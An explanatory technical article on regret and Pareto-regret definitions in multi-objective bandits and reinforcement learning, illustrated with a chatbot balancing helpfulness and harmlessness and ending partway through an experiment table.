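# Regret in multi-objective reinforcement learning and AI alignment

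## Regret with one objective and the Pareto front with several

Regret measures the reward a learner forgoes because it does not know in advance how best to act. It is a standard measure in reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to earn more. With a single reward, some policy (a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions) earns the highest expected reward, and regret is the shortfall from that maximum. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the program several rewards, one for each thing its designers want. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, list training language models for diverse human preferences among its uses. This use is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. A chatbot should be both helpful and harmless, but the more helpful answer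 is sometimes more dangerous. When objectives conflict in this way, usually no single policy is best for all of them, so regret needs another benchmark.

### One reward: the bandit

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner has N actions, or "arms", and T rounds. In each round it picks an arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. It learns nothing about the other arms, so it has to try some that look inferior to find out whether they are.

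Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the highest mean. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines cumulative regret after T rounds as

R(T) = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where aₜ is the arm chosen in round t. The first term is what someone who knew the best arm would expect to earn by playing it throughout. The same quantity has a second form that is often handier: take each arm's gap, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), multiply it by the number of times the learner pulled that arm, and add up. Because the formula uses true means and not the rewards that happened to come up, luck in the payouts drops out. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call its expected value the pseudo-regret. They prefer it because random fluctuations alone rule out, in general, any bound better than order √T on the version built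 from realised rewards.

In this example, a chatbot has four answer styles and is scored, for now, only on helpfulness. The mean scores are 0.9 for style A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D, so the gaps from the best style are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. A chatbot that picks a style uniformly at random loses 0.4 per round on average, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm does much better. It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm's pulls accumulate, and plays the arm with the highest score. An inferior arm stays in contention only until its margin falls below about half its gap, which takes on the order of (log T)/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about (log T)/Δ in total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, with a tuning parameter α > 2, the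 regret is at most the sum over inferior arms of [(2α/Δ)·ln T + α/(α − 2)]. The table compares this bound, for the four styles with α = 3, with a regret of √(NT) and the random chatbot's regret.

| Growth of regret | Total, 10,000 rounds | Average per round | Total, 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T (confidence-bound algorithm, upper bound) | 337 | 0.034 | 500 | 0.0005 |
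| √T (taking √(NT), N = 4) | 200 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| T (random style) | 4,000 | 0.4 | 400,000 | 0.4 |

The first two rows show sublinear regret, which means that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss tends to zero. A hundred times more rounds cut the average loss by a factor of ten under the square-root rate and, in this table, by a factor of nearly seventy under the logarithmic rate. The logarithmic bound is still the worse of the two at 10,000 rounds because constants can outweigh growth rates when there are fewer rounds.

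Both rates are correct, but the logarithmic rate describes one fixed bandit and the square-root rate describes the worst case across all bandits. The logarithmic bound divides by the gap, so it becomes useless when two arms are almost tied. A near-tie does little harm, however, since an arm with gap Δ can add at most Δ·T to the total regret. With two arms, regret is largest when the gap is around √(log T/T), where it reaches roughly √T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(NT) across all bandits. For one fixed bandit with clear gaps, the logarithmic rate is attainable, and Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that does well on every bandit can improve on it.

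### One reward: decisions in sequence

Unlike a bandit, a Markov decision process lets the learner's current choice affect its later options. At each step, the learner takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In the episodic version, it starts again after H steps. A conversation fits this pattern, with the exchange so far as the state and the next reply as the action.

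The learner now chooses a whole policy for each of K episodes, and regret compares expected totals:

Reg(K) = Σₖ (V*ₖ − Vₖ).

Here V*ₖ is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from the starting state of episode k, and Vₖ is the expected total reward of the policy the learner used. With one state and one step per episode, this is the bandit problem.

With S states and N actions, every algorithm has a worst-case expected regret of at least order √(H³SNK). For years the best algorithms matched this only up to extra factors of log K. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed these factors for sufficiently large K. The factors came from the exploration bonus, the analogue of the bandit's margin for uncertainty. Earlier algorithms kept a fixed logarithmic factor in the bonus so that their estimates would almost never fall below the true values.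 Zamir and colleagues let that factor shrink with the number of visits, accepted some underestimates, and bounded the regret they add. With 10 steps per episode, 20 states and 5 actions, for example, reducing the average loss to 1 point out of a possible 10 per episode takes about 100,000 episodes, up to a constant factor, and halving that loss takes four times as many.

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved that logarithmic rates also carry over to tabular MDPs for a broad family of algorithms that act on optimistic estimates. Their bounds move smoothly to the square-root rate as the gaps shrink. The gap is now defined for each state and action together, as the value lost by taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) explains that such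 bounds are useful when the best action beats the others by a clear margin in every state.

### Several rewards: dominance and the Pareto front

Each of these results involves subtracting one number from another, and V* exists because numbers have a single order. With several objectives, every action returns a list of rewards, one per objective, so a policy has a value vector that lists its expected total for each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that value vectors rank policies only partially, whereas scalar values rank them completely. If one policy does better on the first objective and worse on the second, the vectors alone don't determine which policy is better.

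Some policies can still be compared when there are several objectives. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. Qiu and colleagues show that every policy that is not Pareto optimal is dominated by a Pareto-optimal policy. A designer who wants more of every objective therefore loses nothing by considering only Pareto-optimal policies.

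The chatbot now gets its second score, for harmlessness. Higher is better on both.

| Style | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | none |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | none |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | B |

Moving from A to B loses 0.4 of helpfulness and gains 0.3 of harmlessness, and moving from B to C loses another 0.3 of helpfulness and gains 0.4 of harmlessness. None of the three dominates another, and all three are Pareto optimal. B dominates D because it scores 0.1 higher on both objectives. A and C do not dominate D, because D is more harmless than A and more helpful than C. If B were removed, D would therefore become Pareto optimal with its scores unchanged. Pareto optimality only compares a policy with the available alternatives, so a Pareto-optimal policy can still be bad.

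A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no available policy is strictly better on every objective. Every Pareto-optimal policy meets this condition, but so do some dominated ones. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, give a simple example with two arms worth (1, 0) and (1, 1). The (1, 0) arm is weakly Pareto optimal because no arm scores higher on the first objective, even though it has the lowest possible score on the second. In the chatbot example, a fifth style at (0.9, 0.1) would also be weakly Pareto optimal, because A dominates it but no style is more helpful. The Pareto gap, the usual measure of how far an option falls short of the front, is zero for all weakly optimal policies, so regret based on it can be zero even for a dominated policy.

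### What randomising does

So far the chatbot has used one style for every answer. Suppose it instead tosses a fair coin before each answer and uses style A on heads and style C on tails. Its expected helpfulness is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 and its expected harmlessness is the same, so its value vector (0.55, 0.55) dominates B. Any mixture of A and C that uses A with probability between 3/7 and 4/7 also dominates B. B is therefore Pareto optimal among the four fixed styles, but not when the chatbot may randomise.

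This is because mixing two policies produces every point on the straight line between their value vectors, and mixing more of them fills in the area between. For the four styles, the result is a triangle with corners A, C and D. B lies inside the triangle because choosing among A, C and D with equal probability gives B's values, (0.5, 0.5), on average. The triangle's Pareto front is the edge from A to C, where helpfulness and harmlessness add up to 1.1.

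Qiu and colleagues prove that, in episodic problems generally, the value vectors of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. The value vectors of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, do not necessarily fill it. In the example, they are four isolated points.

Related results hold for other ways of adding up rewards. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) study problems where later rewards count for less. They show that every corner of the polytope comes from a deterministic policy, and that the front lies on the polytope's boundary. The policies at neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in just one state, so their algorithm can move along the front from corner to corner instead of comparing all policies. In *Computing the Exact Pareto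 Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) report similar results for long-run averages. They add that anyone whose satisfaction rises with every objective can get the best available result by mixing at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, which for the chatbot means at most two styles.

In a sequential problem the odds of the coin need some care. A coin tossed once, before the episode starts, gives the plain average of the two policies' values. A coin tossed at every visit to the state where they differ generally does not, because the two policies may visit that state at different rates. Luo and Pappas give the correction. To land a fraction b of the way towards the first policy, the learner should take that policy's action with probability

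α = b·ν₁ / (b·ν₁ + (1 − b)·ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time the two policies spend in the state. If the first spends 10% of its time there and the second 30%, the midpoint requires α = 0.25.

Hayes and colleagues note that stochastic policies can be strictly better than deterministic ones, but that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. The chatbot's users could object similarly, because none of them receives an answer that scores (0.55, 0.55). Half get a helpful answer with a harmlessness of 0.2, and the other half get a safe answer that hardly helps. The coin toss therefore improves on B only if policies are judged by their average over many answers.

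### Which benchmark replaces the single optimum?

With or without the coin, no policy is best on both objectives, and the definition of regret has lost the term it subtracts from. A chatbot that always answers in style B shows how much now depends on the replacement. Against the front of the four fixed styles it has no regret at all, while a user who cares only about helpfulness loses 0.4 on every answer. The literature offers three replacements:

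- **The front.** Regret is the distance between the learner's value vector and the Pareto front, so any point on the front is as good as any other.
- **A utility.** A function chosen in advance turns each value vector into one number, which restores a single optimum and makes everything depend on whether the function matches what people want.
- **A set of policies.** The learner returns several policies and regret measures what the whole collection lacks, an approach that suits cases where, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, observe, the utility is often unknown while learning is under way.

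## How Pareto regret is defined

Measuring regret against the Pareto front requires a number for how far a value vector falls short of the front. *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms* (Drugan and Nowe, 2013) proposed the Pareto gap, which most later work on multi-objective bandits has used. Researchers compute Pareto regret by accumulating this gap over rounds, but they do so in two ways that can give completely different results.

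### The Pareto gap

Drugan and Nowe define an arm's gap as the smallest ε that, when added to its mean reward in every objective, gives a vector that nothing on the front dominates. Style D scores (0.4, 0.4). Adding 0.05 to both scores gives (0.45, 0.45), which B at (0.5, 0.5) still dominates. Adding 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.5), which B equals but does not dominate, so D's gap is 0.1.

Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, approach the same number from the other side. For them the gap is the largest ε such that, after the addition, some rival still does at least as well on every objective. A rival can manage this only if ε is no larger than its smallest advantage, and the gap therefore belongs to the rival whose smallest advantage is largest. This gives the working formula

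Δ(a) = max over rivals a′ of minᵢ [μᵢ(a′) − μᵢ(a)], or zero if that is negative,

where μᵢ(a) is arm a's mean reward on objective i. For D, the calculation looks like this.

| Rival | Advantage in helpfulness | Advantage in harmlessness | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The largest entry in the last column is 0.1. A and C don't affect the result, although each beats D by 0.5 on one objective. Every rival's smaller advantage over B is negative, so the cut-off sets B's gap to zero.

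### Fixed styles or mixtures as rivals

The formula does not specify which alternatives to include in the comparison. If the chatbot may randomise, they include an even mixture of A and C, which is worth (0.55, 0.55) and beats D by 0.15 on both objectives.

| Style | Gap against the fixed styles | Gap when mixtures count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.15 |

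B's regret rises from zero to 0.05 on every answer, even though its scores stay the same. A reported Pareto regret therefore means little unless the reader knows which class of policies was the benchmark.

Davoodi and Maghsudi (2025), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, argue for the stricter benchmark. A learner that plays many rounds can get the mixture's average by alternating between A and C, without tossing a coin. They call a Pareto-optimal arm "efficient" if no mixture of the other Pareto-optimal arms does at least as well on every objective, a condition that a linear program can check. Only A and C are efficient among the four styles.

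Elahi and colleagues give a reason to keep arms like B. They consider three arms worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). An even mixture of the first two beats the third by 0.1 on both objectives, but if a later application requires at least 0.3 on each objective from a single arm, only the third qualifies. Under the same requirement for the chatbot, A fails on harmlessness and C fails on helpfulness, so B is the best style left.

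The gap also depends on units, because it adds the same amount to each objective. If the designers score harmlessness out of 10 instead of out of 1, without changing the chatbot, D's gap when mixtures count rises from 0.15 to about 0.27. The best rival is now a mixture that uses A about two thirds of the time, because a small lead in harmlessness has become a large number, which leaves room to trade some of it for helpfulness. Using the gap therefore sets how much harmlessness is worth one point of helpfulness, even if the designers didn't intend to choose this.

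### Why the measure is lenient

Qiu and colleagues extend the gap from arms to policies and give it an equivalent form:

gap(π) = sup over Pareto-optimal π* of inf over weights λ of λ·(V(π*) − V(π)).

Here V(π) is the value vector of policy π, and the weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. "Sup" and "inf" are the highest and lowest values that can be reached or approached. For a given rival π*, the inner expression is the smallest weighted average of the rival's advantages over all choices of weights. A weighted average is never below its smallest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight is on it, so the result is the smallest advantage, as in the working formula. This form needs no cut-off at zero, because a Pareto-optimal policy can serve as its own rival, with a difference of zero, and any other policy has a Pareto-optimal rival that dominates it.

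The leniency comes from fixing the rival first and then choosing weights in the learner's favour, separately for each rival. The formula puts all the weight on harmlessness, where D is ahead, when it compares D with A, and all the weight on helpfulness when it compares D with C, although no single user holds both views. A user who cares only about helpfulness loses 0.5 whenever the chatbot answers in style D, and one who weights the objectives equally loses 0.15. Both losses exceed D's gap of 0.1 against the fixed styles, and Elahi and colleagues note that the gap is never larger than the loss under any fixed weights.

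When mixtures count as rivals, the gap exactly equals the loss of the user whose weights suit the learner best. This holds because the available value vectors then form a convex set, so von Neumann's minimax theorem lets the two steps be swapped. For D, the user with equal weights loses 0.15, and every other user loses more.

The gap can therefore be smaller for an option that fails on one objective than for a balanced one. Suppose a new style scored (0.85, 0), nearly as helpful as A but with no harmlessness. A beats it by 0.05 on helpfulness and by 0.2 on harmlessness, so the new style's gap is 0.05, half that of D, which is mediocre but balanced. Davoodi and Maghsudi object that the measure hardly penalises poor performance on the objectives a learner neglects. Their own definition compares the learner with a given Pareto-optimal arm and requires the shortfall to stay within the bound on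 every objective, so the largest shortfall counts. Against A, D's shortfall would then be 0.5.

A related complaint is that a learner can keep this kind of regret low by optimising one objective and ignoring the rest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Multi-Objective Online Learning* that the problem lies in Pareto optimality, not in their regret. A policy that is best on one objective normally counts as Pareto optimal, so its distance to the front is zero. The reply is correct, but it implies that closeness to the front is a modest aim. *Multi-Objective min-max Online Convex Optimization* (2025) calls Jiang and colleagues' measure a "weak regret metric".

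### What a gap of zero means

An arm can have a gap of zero without being Pareto optimal. For example, Guan and Xu's two arms have values (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first arm dominates the second, but they are equal on the first objective, so the first arm's smallest advantage is 0 and the second arm's gap is zero.

The same pair shows why the definition's wording matters. *Multi-Objective Generalized Linear Bandits* (2019) defines the gap as the smallest amount that makes an arm Pareto optimal when added to all its expected rewards. The (1, 0) arm has no smallest amount, because adding nothing leaves it dominated and adding any positive amount is enough. Guan and Xu instead use the infimum of the sufficient amounts, which is zero for this arm.

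Qiu and colleagues proved that the policies with zero gap are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no rival is strictly better on every objective, and a positive gap means that such a rival exists. Jiang and colleagues state that the gap is zero exactly when a decision is Pareto optimal, but the pair of arms above is a counterexample. Pareto optimality and weak Pareto optimality coincide if every policy that is not Pareto optimal is worse than some Pareto-optimal policy on every objective, as D is worse than B.

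Exact ties may be rare in measured scores, but near-ties have almost the same effect. If the dominated arm were (0.99, 0), its gap would be only 0.01, even though it would still score a full point lower on the second objective.

Ties can also come from the choice of objectives. In *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, Guan and Xu (2026) point out that adding an objective on which all arms always earn the same reward makes Pareto regret zero for every learner. If the chatbot's designers added a score for replying in the user's language, and all four styles scored 1 on it, no style could be strictly better than another on all three objectives. D's gap would drop from 0.1 to zero even though its answers had not improved.

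Davoodi and Maghsudi give a more extreme case, with three arms worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The third arm has a gap of zero against fixed arms, because each of the other two beats it on one objective and ties with it on the other. An algorithm could play the third arm in every round and have no Pareto regret. If mixtures of arms also count, the third arm's gap is 0.5, because alternating between the other two earns (0.5, 0.5) on average.

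Elahi and colleagues also study an alternative, Pareto-violation regret, which adds one unit of regret whenever the learner picks a dominated arm. Picking either the (1, 0) arm or the worthless one therefore adds regret. However, this measure does not reflect how much the learner loses. D adds one unit per answer at its actual scores of (0.4, 0.4), and would add the same at (0.1, 0.1) or (0.49, 0.49).

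### Adding up gaps or comparing totals

In stochastic bandits, where each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, Pareto regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms played:

R(T) = Σₜ Δ(aₜ).

With one objective this reduces to the ordinary regret of a bandit. The other version makes a single comparison after the last round. Write Lᵢ for the learner's total reward on objective i, and Gᵢ(a) for the total that arm a would have earned if the learner had played it throughout. The regret is then

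R(T) = max over arms a of minᵢ [Gᵢ(a) − Lᵢ], or zero if that is negative.

Guan and Xu describe a positive value as the largest uniform improvement that one fixed arm offers over the learner. The table below applies both versions to two chatbots over 1,000 answers, using mean scores to remove the effect of chance.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Available styles | Sum of gaps | Gap of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
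| Alternates A and D | A, B, C, D | 50 | 0 |
| Alternates A and C | A, B, C, D and a new style at (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 150 |

The chatbot that alternates A and D uses D 500 times, with a regret of 0.1 each time, for a total of 50, or 0.05 per answer. Its totals are 650 for helpfulness and 300 for harmlessness. Using A throughout would have earned 900 and 200, and using B throughout would have earned 500 and 500. No single style beats the chatbot on both totals, so the regret on totals is zero. The losses from D don't show up in this measure because the gains from A's helpfulness offset them.

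In the second row, neither A nor C is a mistake on its own, because A is more helpful than the new style and C is more harmless, so the sum of gaps is zero. But the chatbot ends with 550 on each objective, while the new style would have earned 700 on each, a loss of 0.15 per answer. The sum of gaps doesn't include this loss because the loss comes from the combination of answers rather than any single one.

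Part of the disagreement comes from comparing only against fixed arms. If mixtures of arms are included and mean rewards stay fixed, the sum of gaps can never exceed the gap of the totals. This is because the gap is then the minimum of many linear functions of the value vector, so its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. Alternating A and D now has a regret of 0.075 per answer under either version. The loss against the style at (0.7, 0.7) still appears only in the totals.

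Comparing totals is also the natural choice in the adversarial setting, where rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, so arms have no fixed means from which to compute a gap. One could instead compute a gap from each round's rewards and add these up, but Jiang and colleagues show with a small example that this fails. A learner picks a number x between −2 and 2 in each round, and all objectives have the same loss, which alternates between x and −x. Over an even number of rounds, every fixed choice has a total loss of zero, so a learner that always picks 1 does as well as any of them. Its round-by-round gaps are still large. When the loss is x, choosing −2 would have been better by 3, and when it is −x, choosing 2 would have been better by 1. The gaps add up to 2T after T rounds (the paper prints 3T), which would normally indicate a learner that never improves. The sum is large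 because the learner is compared with a different choice each round, and because gaps cannot be negative, so good rounds never offset bad ones.

The version on totals applies the cut-off only once, at the end, but it can still discard information. Measured against the original four styles, a chatbot that alternates between A and C finishes 50 points ahead of B on both objectives after 1,000 answers. No fixed style does better on both, so the chatbot's regret is zero, the same as if it had only matched B.

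### Repairing the adversarial definition

Xu and Klabjan introduced the comparison of totals for adversarial bandits in 2023, but their definition sometimes gives no number. As Guan and Xu restate it, the regret is the smallest ε that, when added to every objective of the learner's total, makes that total incomparable with every vector on the front. Incomparable here means that the shifted total is strictly higher than the vector on some objective and strictly lower on another. The table shows the three cases in which the definition gives no number, using a learner whose total is (0, 0) as an example.

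| What goes wrong | Totals of the arms | Values of ε that work | Regret after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value works | (1, 1) | none | 1 |
| No smallest value exists | (1, 2) | all strictly between 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Tied arms remove each other from the front | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | no front to compare with | 1 |

In the first case, the shifted total is below (1, 1) on both objectives, then equal to it, then above it on both, so it is never incomparable. In the second, the total must exceed the arm's 1 on the first objective while staying below its 2 on the second. Any value slightly above 1 works, so there is no smallest one. The third problem is that the definition of the front excludes an arm whenever another arm does at least as well on every objective, so two arms with identical totals exclude each other. Read literally, the condition then holds for any ε, including zero, and every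 learner has zero regret.

The first two problems come from the original definition of the gap. The text of Drugan and Nowe's paper also uses the strict sense of incomparable. In that sense, D has no gap, because raising both its scores equally can never make it better than B on one objective and worse on the other. A table in the paper uses a looser sense, in which two vectors are incomparable if neither dominates the other. Equal vectors are incomparable in this sense, so D's gap is 0.1.

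Guan and Xu's repair, published in September 2026, makes three changes. It keeps one copy of any total that several arms share, so the front is never empty. It requires only that no vector on the front dominate the shifted total, and it takes the infimum of the values of ε that achieve this instead of their minimum. Guan and Xu prove that the repaired regret always equals the formula for totals given above. They also prove that if all arms have different totals and at least one ε meets the 2023 definition's condition, the repaired regret is the infimum of the values that meet it.

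The repaired version also covers more learners. Xu and Klabjan's definition applies only if every vector on the front is at least as high as the learner's total on every objective. A chatbot that always answers in style D does not meet this condition, because it is more harmless than A and more helpful than C. The repaired formula gives it a regret of 0.1 per answer, the same as the sum of its gaps. The repair does not make the measure stricter, however. A learner with a total of (T, 0) still has zero regret when another arm would have earned (T, T).

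## What low Pareto regret guarantees and what it ignores

Low Pareto regret guarantees that no single alternative would have done much better on every objective at once. Algorithms can achieve it about as fast as they can find the best arm in a bandit with one objective, because they only need to optimise one of the objectives. The measure's main weakness is that it lets them ignore the rest.

### Pareto UCB1

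Drugan and Nowe introduced both Pareto UCB1 and the Pareto gap in a 2013 paper. Pareto UCB1 adapts the confidence-bound algorithm for ordinary bandits.

1. Play every arm once.
2. Add a margin to each arm's average reward, the same amount on every objective. After n rounds the margin is √(2·ln(n·(dm)^¼)/nₐ), where nₐ is the number of times the algorithm has played arm a, d is the number of objectives and m is the number of Pareto-optimal arms.
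3. Keep the arms whose raised averages no other arm's raised averages dominate.
4. Play one of these arms at random, each with the same probability, then update its average and return to step 2.

In practice nobody knows m in advance, so Drugan and Nowe also tested a version that uses the total number of arms instead, with similar results. They proved that the expected Pareto regret after T rounds is at most the sum, over dominated arms, of

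8·ln(T·(dm)^¼)/Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3)·Δ(a).

For the chatbot, D is the only dominated style, and its gap is 0.1. After 10,000 answers, the bound on regret is about 773, compared with a regret of 1,000 for a chatbot that always used D. After a million answers, the bound is about 1,142, compared with 100,000 for always using D. The actual regret should be much lower than the bound. If every average equalled the true mean, D would remain after step 3 only while its margin exceeded B's by more than 0.1. The chatbot would then use D for roughly 600 of the first 10,000 answers, giving a regret of about 60.

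Drugan and Nowe wanted the algorithm to play all Pareto-optimal arms fairly, because they assumed nobody could say beforehand which was better. In a test with 20 arms, four of them Pareto optimal, each of the four received 17% or 18% of the plays. The chatbot would likewise use A, B and C about equally often and average about 0.53 on both objectives. This balance comes from the random draw in step 4, but the regret bound doesn't depend on that draw. The proof relies only on the chosen arm having survived step 3, so an algorithm that always picked the most helpful survivor would have the same bound.

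The bound also doesn't limit how often the algorithm plays dominated arms with a gap of zero. Davoodi and Maghsudi point out that, with arms worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), Pareto UCB1 keeps playing the (0, 0) arm. Without noise, that arm survives step 3 whenever the algorithm has played it less often than both others, because its larger margin then puts it ahead of each other arm on the objective where they tie.

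### One objective is enough

Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, proved that Pareto regret on the totals is at most the ordinary regret on any single objective. With Gᵢ(a) for the total that arm a would have earned on objective i, and Lᵢ for the learner's own total, the following holds for any arm a and any objective j:

minᵢ [Gᵢ(a) − Lᵢ] ≤ Gⱼ(a) − Lⱼ ≤ max over arms b of Gⱼ(b) − Lⱼ.

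The left inequality holds because the smallest of several numbers is no larger than any one of them. The right one holds because the best arm on objective j earns at least as much on that objective as arm a. The last expression is the learner's ordinary regret on objective j. It bounds the left-hand side for every arm, so it also bounds the maximum over arms, which is the Pareto regret.

Unlike Pareto regret, ordinary regret can be negative, because a learner that switches between arms may beat every fixed arm. Guan and Xu therefore replace negative values of ordinary regret with zero, which can raise the average. For example, a learner that finishes 100 points ahead of the best fixed arm on one objective half the time and 100 behind half the time has an expected regret of zero on that objective, but an average of 50 after the replacement. They also show that the result holds for any fixed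 weighted average of the objectives.

The sum of gaps has the same property, because an arm's gap is never larger than its loss under any fixed weights, including those that put all the weight on one objective.

Any algorithm for ordinary bandits therefore becomes an algorithm for Pareto regret once someone picks an objective. Xu and Klabjan's method, MO-KS, runs a standard confidence-bound algorithm on the chosen objective if rewards are random, and EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, if an adversary sets them. Its regret grows as log T in the random case and √T in the adversarial case, up to constants and smaller factors. No algorithm can improve on these rates in general, because the problem is an ordinary bandit when all the objectives are identical.

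A chatbot that learns only from helpfulness scores, and never looks at harmlessness scores, has a better Pareto regret guarantee than Pareto UCB1. With the confidence-bound algorithm for one reward, its regret on helpfulness is at most 337 after 10,000 answers and 500 after a million. By the reduction, the same bounds apply to its Pareto regret, and they are less than half of Pareto UCB1's bounds of 773 and 1,142. The chatbot ends up using A for nearly every answer.

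Ignoring objectives can even make a learner more robust. Xu and Klabjan describe an attacker who secretly lowers the rewards of some arms so that a dominated arm looks good. By lowering rewards by a total of order log T, the attacker can make Pareto UCB1 play the dominated arm in all but about log T rounds, so its regret grows linearly with T. They argue that their algorithms would keep regret to order √T under the same attack.

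MO-KS is in tension with Xu and Klabjan's reasons for using Pareto regret. They object to scalarisation, which turns the value vector into one number, because a policy that is optimal for one scalarisation function may do badly under another. But MO-KS is itself a scalarisation that gives one objective all the weight. They say that the theorem holds whichever objective is chosen, and suggest that a recommender system might use the click rate. They also say that future measures could cover unfairness.

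### How the easiest objective sets the rate

If optimizing any one objective is enough, a learner should choose the one whose best arm it can find fastest. Guan and Xu built an algorithm on this idea in April 2026, for arms with fixed reward distributions. Let gⱼ be the lead of the best arm over the runner-up on objective j, or zero if they tie, and let g be the largest of these leads. The algorithm isn't given the objective with the largest lead, so it has to search for it.

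- For each objective, it keeps the two arms with the highest upper confidence bounds.
- It picks the objective whose two arms have the largest combined margin of uncertainty, and plays the more uncertain of the two. One play reveals that arm's reward on all objectives.
- Once the leader's lower bound on some objective exceeds the runner-up's upper bound, it commits to that leader for all remaining rounds.

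With N arms, the expected Pareto regret is at most 64·N·log T/g, plus a term for the first play of each arm and another that vanishes as T grows. Before the algorithm commits, each play adds at most four times the chosen arm's margin to the regret. That margin is at least g/4, because otherwise the algorithm would already have found a winner on the easiest objective. Since an arm's margin shrinks with the square root of its number of plays, each arm gets at most 32·log T/g² plays before the algorithm commits. Summing the regret over these plays gives the main term of the bound. After the algorithm commits, the regret stops growing unless the confidence bounds were wrong, which is very unlikely.

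Guan and Xu illustrate the result with a hard objective, on which the best arm's lead is 0.001, and an easy one, on which the lead is 1. Ordinary regret grows in proportion to 1/0.001 = 1,000 on the hard objective and to 1 on the easy one. Pareto regret grows at the easy objective's rate. The algorithm identifies the best arm on the easy objective after a few plays and never identifies the best arm on the hard one. If helpfulness is easy to score and differences in harmlessness are subtle, the chatbot would settle on the most helpful style for that reason alone.

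The matching lower bound uses arms that each give the same reward on every objective. Any algorithm that does well on all such problems has a regret of at least (3/8)·(N − 1)·log T/g in the long run. No algorithm can therefore achieve a better rate across all problems, although particular ones may be easier.

Guan and Xu assume that every arm that is best on some objective is Pareto optimal. A fifth chatbot style at (0.9, 0.1), tied with A on helpfulness, would violate this. The assumption makes success on a single objective more meaningful, but the regret bound hardly needs it, since a dominated arm that ties for best on an objective has a gap of zero anyway. An arm that is strictly best on an objective is always Pareto optimal, because no other arm matches it on that objective. The algorithm only commits to arms that appear to be strictly best, so with very high probability it ends on a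 Pareto-optimal arm, which is a stronger guarantee than low Pareto regret. If every objective has a tie for first place, g is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

The constant of 64 is also large. For the chatbot, g is 0.4, so the main term of the bound is about 5,900 after 10,000 answers, which is more than the worst possible Pareto regret of 1,000. Pareto UCB1's bound is lower for this problem and would stay lower unless D trailed B by less than about 0.013. The new bound is better when many dominated arms lie just below the front, because Pareto UCB1 has to rule each of them out.

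### Experiments with music and video

Guan and Xu tested the algorithm on two datasets. In the Spotify data, each arm is a music genre, and playing it draws a random track scored for popularity, danceability, energy, loudness, acousticness and valence (how cheerful it sounds). In the KuaiRec data, each arm is a video, and each of the 26 objectives is the share of the video that one group of users watched. Each test used ten arms and a million rounds, with 60 runs for each group of tests. "Misleading" sets contain dominated arms that look almost Pareto optimal, "friendly" sets contain arms near the Pareto front that add almost no regret when played, and "easy" sets have few arms near the front.

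They also recorded a fairness regret. In each round, it measures how far the chosen arm's lowest score on any objective falls below the best such score among all arms. For the chatbot, B has the best lowest score, 0.5, so A adds 0.3 to this regret per answer, while D adds only 0.1 even though it is dominated. The table compares the new algorithm with Pareto UCB1 and with scalarised UCB, which uses a fixed set of weighted sums.

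| Test | Pareto regret, new algorithm | Pareto UCB1 | Scalarised UCB | Fairness regret, new algorithm | Pareto UCB1 | Scalarised UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, misleading | 3.05 | 2,585 | 1,435 | 127,000 | 167,000 | 107,000 |
| Spotify, friendly | 0.12 | 212 | 65 | 140,000 | 216,000 | 155,000 |
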